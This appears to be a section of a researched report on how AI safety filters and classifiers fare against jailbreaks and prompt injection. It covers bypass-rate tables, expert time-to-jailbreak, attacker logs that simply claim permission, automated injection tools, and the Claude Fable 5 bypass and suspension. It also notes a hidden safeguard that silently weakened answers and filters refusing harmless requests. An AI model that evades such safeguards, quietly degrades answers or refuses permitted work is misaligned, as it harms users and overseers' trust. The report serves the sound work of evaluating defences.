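To reduce computation, the researchers added a first check called a *linear probe*, which is a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already calculates while generating text. The probe therefore adds almost no computation of its own. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to the full classifier, and the final score combines both results. Only about 5.5% of traffic reached the full classifier. Because the probe uses the model's internal calculations, the revised system is more than an input-level repair, and Ball and colleagues'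 impossibility proof doesn't apply to it.

The table compares the versions. A bypass counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts by testers | Serious bypasses | Bypasses per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (original pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
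| Original pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system. The only serious bypass took 30 hours to find, and it didn't get sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. But one bypass in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4 per 100,000, at 95% confidence, which is higher than the rate measured for the original pair. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests. The results therefore don't establish that the newest system is harder to break. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using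 automated tools and a lot of effort.

The drop in compute is clearer than the drop in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05%, or one in every 2,000 requests, with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But their own figure for the original pair is 0.073%, so refusals fell much less than that comparison suggests. Because real attacks are rare, honest users probably receive most of these refusals.

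### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. On the first, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that made the model comply with 98% of harmful requests about biology. On the second, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack, which worked on 89% of requests. The institute expects a novice would take far longer, but its experts found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested.

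Seven hours is a substantial increase, but only one working day. If an expert's time is worth $200 an hour, finding the bypass costs about $1,400. This may deter someone acting on impulse, but an organised group could easily pay it.

Protection also varies a lot within and between models. Davies (2025), a member of the institute's red team, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' work on safeguards, including separate classifiers, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

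Uneven protection can create false confidence. A customer who reads that a model resisted experts for hours may not realise that the result applies only to biology. A filter is also almost useless on a model whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can run the model without it. The developer of such a model can't fix weaknesses in copies people already have.

### What attackers' own logs contain

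Expert tests measure what a determined attacker could do, but most attackers may try much less. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Cisco Talos, published a study of prompt logs that attackers had left behind while using AI systems. The logs, which covered malicious software, large-scale criminal campaigns and searches for software flaws, contained no elaborate encoding or similarly sophisticated tricks. Attackers often just claimed to have permission, and the models complied.

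One attacker who knew little about programming wanted software to flood other computers with traffic, and already seemed to control nearly 2,000 television devices. The model supplied the basic software before it began to object. It kept objecting after that, so the attacker had to work hard to get it to fix problems. Another attacker, after a refusal, switched to an uncensored model and completed the task with it.

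Cisco Talos concluded that skill largely determined what attackers achieved. Experts built highly effective systems, while novices produced tools with limited functions and struggled to improve them. Lack of skill seems to have held the novices back more than the safeguards did. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that the attackers used mostly closed models, which run on a company's servers. The guarded models evidently still appealed to attackers even though uncensored alternatives existed.

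These findings are strong evidence that safeguards often fail to stop unskilled attackers in cybersecurity. But we can't tell from the logs how many attackers gave up after a refusal, since those who gave up early would leave little record. The study also doesn't distinguish between filters and refusals that developers trained into the models.

Cybersecurity is especially hard to filter because attackers and defenders make many of the same requests. A filter that blocks searches for software flaws also blocks the people who want to fix them. Cisco Talos has argued that organisations should be able to choose their own safeguards, so that a fixed set doesn't interrupt an investigation. UK AISI suggests that a subject with fewer harmless uses may be easier to protect without hindering honest users.

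### Secrecy and query limits

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, developers shouldn't depend on a secret design, but secrecy still makes attacks harder. An attacker who doesn't know how a filter works has to use some of his attempts to find out. If he sees only that the system blocked him, he can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Sharma and colleagues described their system's architecture to testers but left some details out of the published paper for security.

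The advantage of secrecy shrinks as attackers collect replies, compare notes or practise on similar systems, and secrecy can also harm users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its documentation disclosed a safeguard that would detect requests about developing the most advanced language models and make the answers less effective without telling the user. Willison (2026) describes the outcry that followed in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible. A hidden safeguard like this may waste an attacker's time, but an honest researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model made a mistake or the safeguard weakened the reply.

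Query limits work best against attacks that need many attempts. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that in 2026 the institute's automated attack defeated Constitutional Classifiers and a similar OpenAI filter, but only with hundreds of thousands of queries that set off many flags. A filter that checks each exchange separately takes no account of earlier flags, whereas a monitoring system that counts them across queries could close the account long before the attack succeeded. The institute attacked OpenAI's filter from accounts exempt from bans, and notes that an ordinary account would probably have lost access.

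Counting flags can also harm honest users less than a stricter filter would. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages, and the service closes an account after ten flags. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages can expect half a flag. If the flags are independent, the chance of ten or more is less than one in a billion. But they often won't be independent. A chemist whose work triggers the filter 2% of the time would expect 20 flags in 1,000 messages and lose the account, so a person should review such accounts before the service closes them.

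An attacker can spread his search over many accounts. If he needs 100,000 flagged attempts and each account survives ten, he needs 10,000 accounts. The accounts may cost more than the queries, but that cost falls if accounts become cheaper or he finds a more efficient search. The service can respond by looking for similar prompts across accounts, which requires it to keep records. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, and acknowledged that this had real downsides with customers.

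Limits do much less against an attack that needs few attempts. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, successful searches against even the most resistant detector took a median of only 46 queries. The attackers in Cisco Talos's logs often just claimed to have permission, which takes hardly any searching.

### When patches generalise

Once monitoring reveals a bypass, the developer can block it, but attackers may already be working on the next one. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google manages this cycle for Gemini in its email and office software. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tools, outside researchers and public reports. Its security teams reproduce each attack and add it to a catalogue.

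The quickest response is what Gavish calls a "point fix", such as a rule that blocks a particular text pattern, which requires only a change of settings. Google's slower response is to generate variants of the attack, retrain its detectors on some of them and test the detectors on the rest. Google also uses the variants to improve its instructions to models and to train Gemini.

A text pattern blocks the last attack and close variants of it, but an attacker can usually reword the attack. Rules about actions generalise better. If an assistant must ask the user before sending a file, the rule applies to every injection that tries to send a file, whatever its wording.

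It is harder to tell whether retraining generalises. Testing a detector on variants it hasn't seen can reveal whether it has only memorised its examples. But if the training and test variants come from the same original attacks, a good score doesn't show that the detector would recognise a new technique. A better test would exclude some techniques from the training data entirely. Google also compares simulated attacks with and without each defence, but it's unclear from Gavish's account how well the patches work because it gives no success rates.

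More training examples don't necessarily help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment in which university researchers in Canada, China and Sweden ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small language model on 560 tasks. They then retrained two copies of the model, one on each tool's successful attacks, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The table shows the result of the most successful attack against each copy.

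| Tool that supplied the training attacks | Tasks on which the tool succeeded | Successful attacks collected | Test tasks hijacked after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 69% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| RL-Hammer | 33% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence. With only 40 tasks, the difference could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the researchers tried. They had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked, so the percentages overstate how often an ordinary task would fail.

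The researchers attribute the result at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a technique that works, it tends to reuse it with different wording. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording rather than technique. A model trained on their output may therefore learn to resist thousands of versions of a few attacks.

The researchers' system, PIPETTE, sorts attacks by technique and rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who revised their text about 250 times hijacked up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. PIPETTE changes the model's weights, but developers who train filters on collected attacks could also find that many of those attacks repeat the same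 techniques. Customers can learn little from a vendor's claim to have trained on thousands of attacks unless they know how many techniques those attacks represent.

Even a patch for a known attack needs an independent check. According to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI made a patch, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying it.

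### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported bypass led the US government to restrict a model already in public use. Anthropic had released two models on June 9. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work, and released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model but stronger safeguards, to the general public.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this safety margin, a minor bypass would usually unlock only one of those requests. Users could notice the margin. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless messages.

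Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, and the US government learned of it. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Stan (2026) described this in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* as apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

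An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had raised national security fears, and that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused Anthropic of not taking requests to fix the problem seriously. Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities.

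Anthropic countered that the bypass was narrow and that the technique had found a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company argued that if every narrow bypass led to a recall, developers could hardly release any new models. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The source also said that Anthropic had never refused to fix a problem.

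Anthropic's later account added that, in one case, Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If that's right, the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, Amazon declined to discuss the details, and neither Axios nor Fox Business gave technical evidence for the officials' more serious account.

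Fortune (2026) reported that the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos again on June 26. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

The main technical change was a new classifier trained to detect the reported technique. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable could still find the flaws if a request got past the filter, and that a classifier tuned to one technique doesn't stop undiscovered ones.

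The classifier may not have been the only reason for the government's decision. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a notice that attributes the withdrawal of the controls to an evaluation of "diversion risks" and doesn't mention a particular filter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The government kept the option of reimposing the controls. In July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that the controls had been imposed without an interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global,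 2026).

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under the draft, severity depends on how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others can find it. The Fable bypass would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's account is correct, but very high if it opened the model's full cyber abilities. A shared scale could not have settled that disagreement unless both sides had also shared their evidence.
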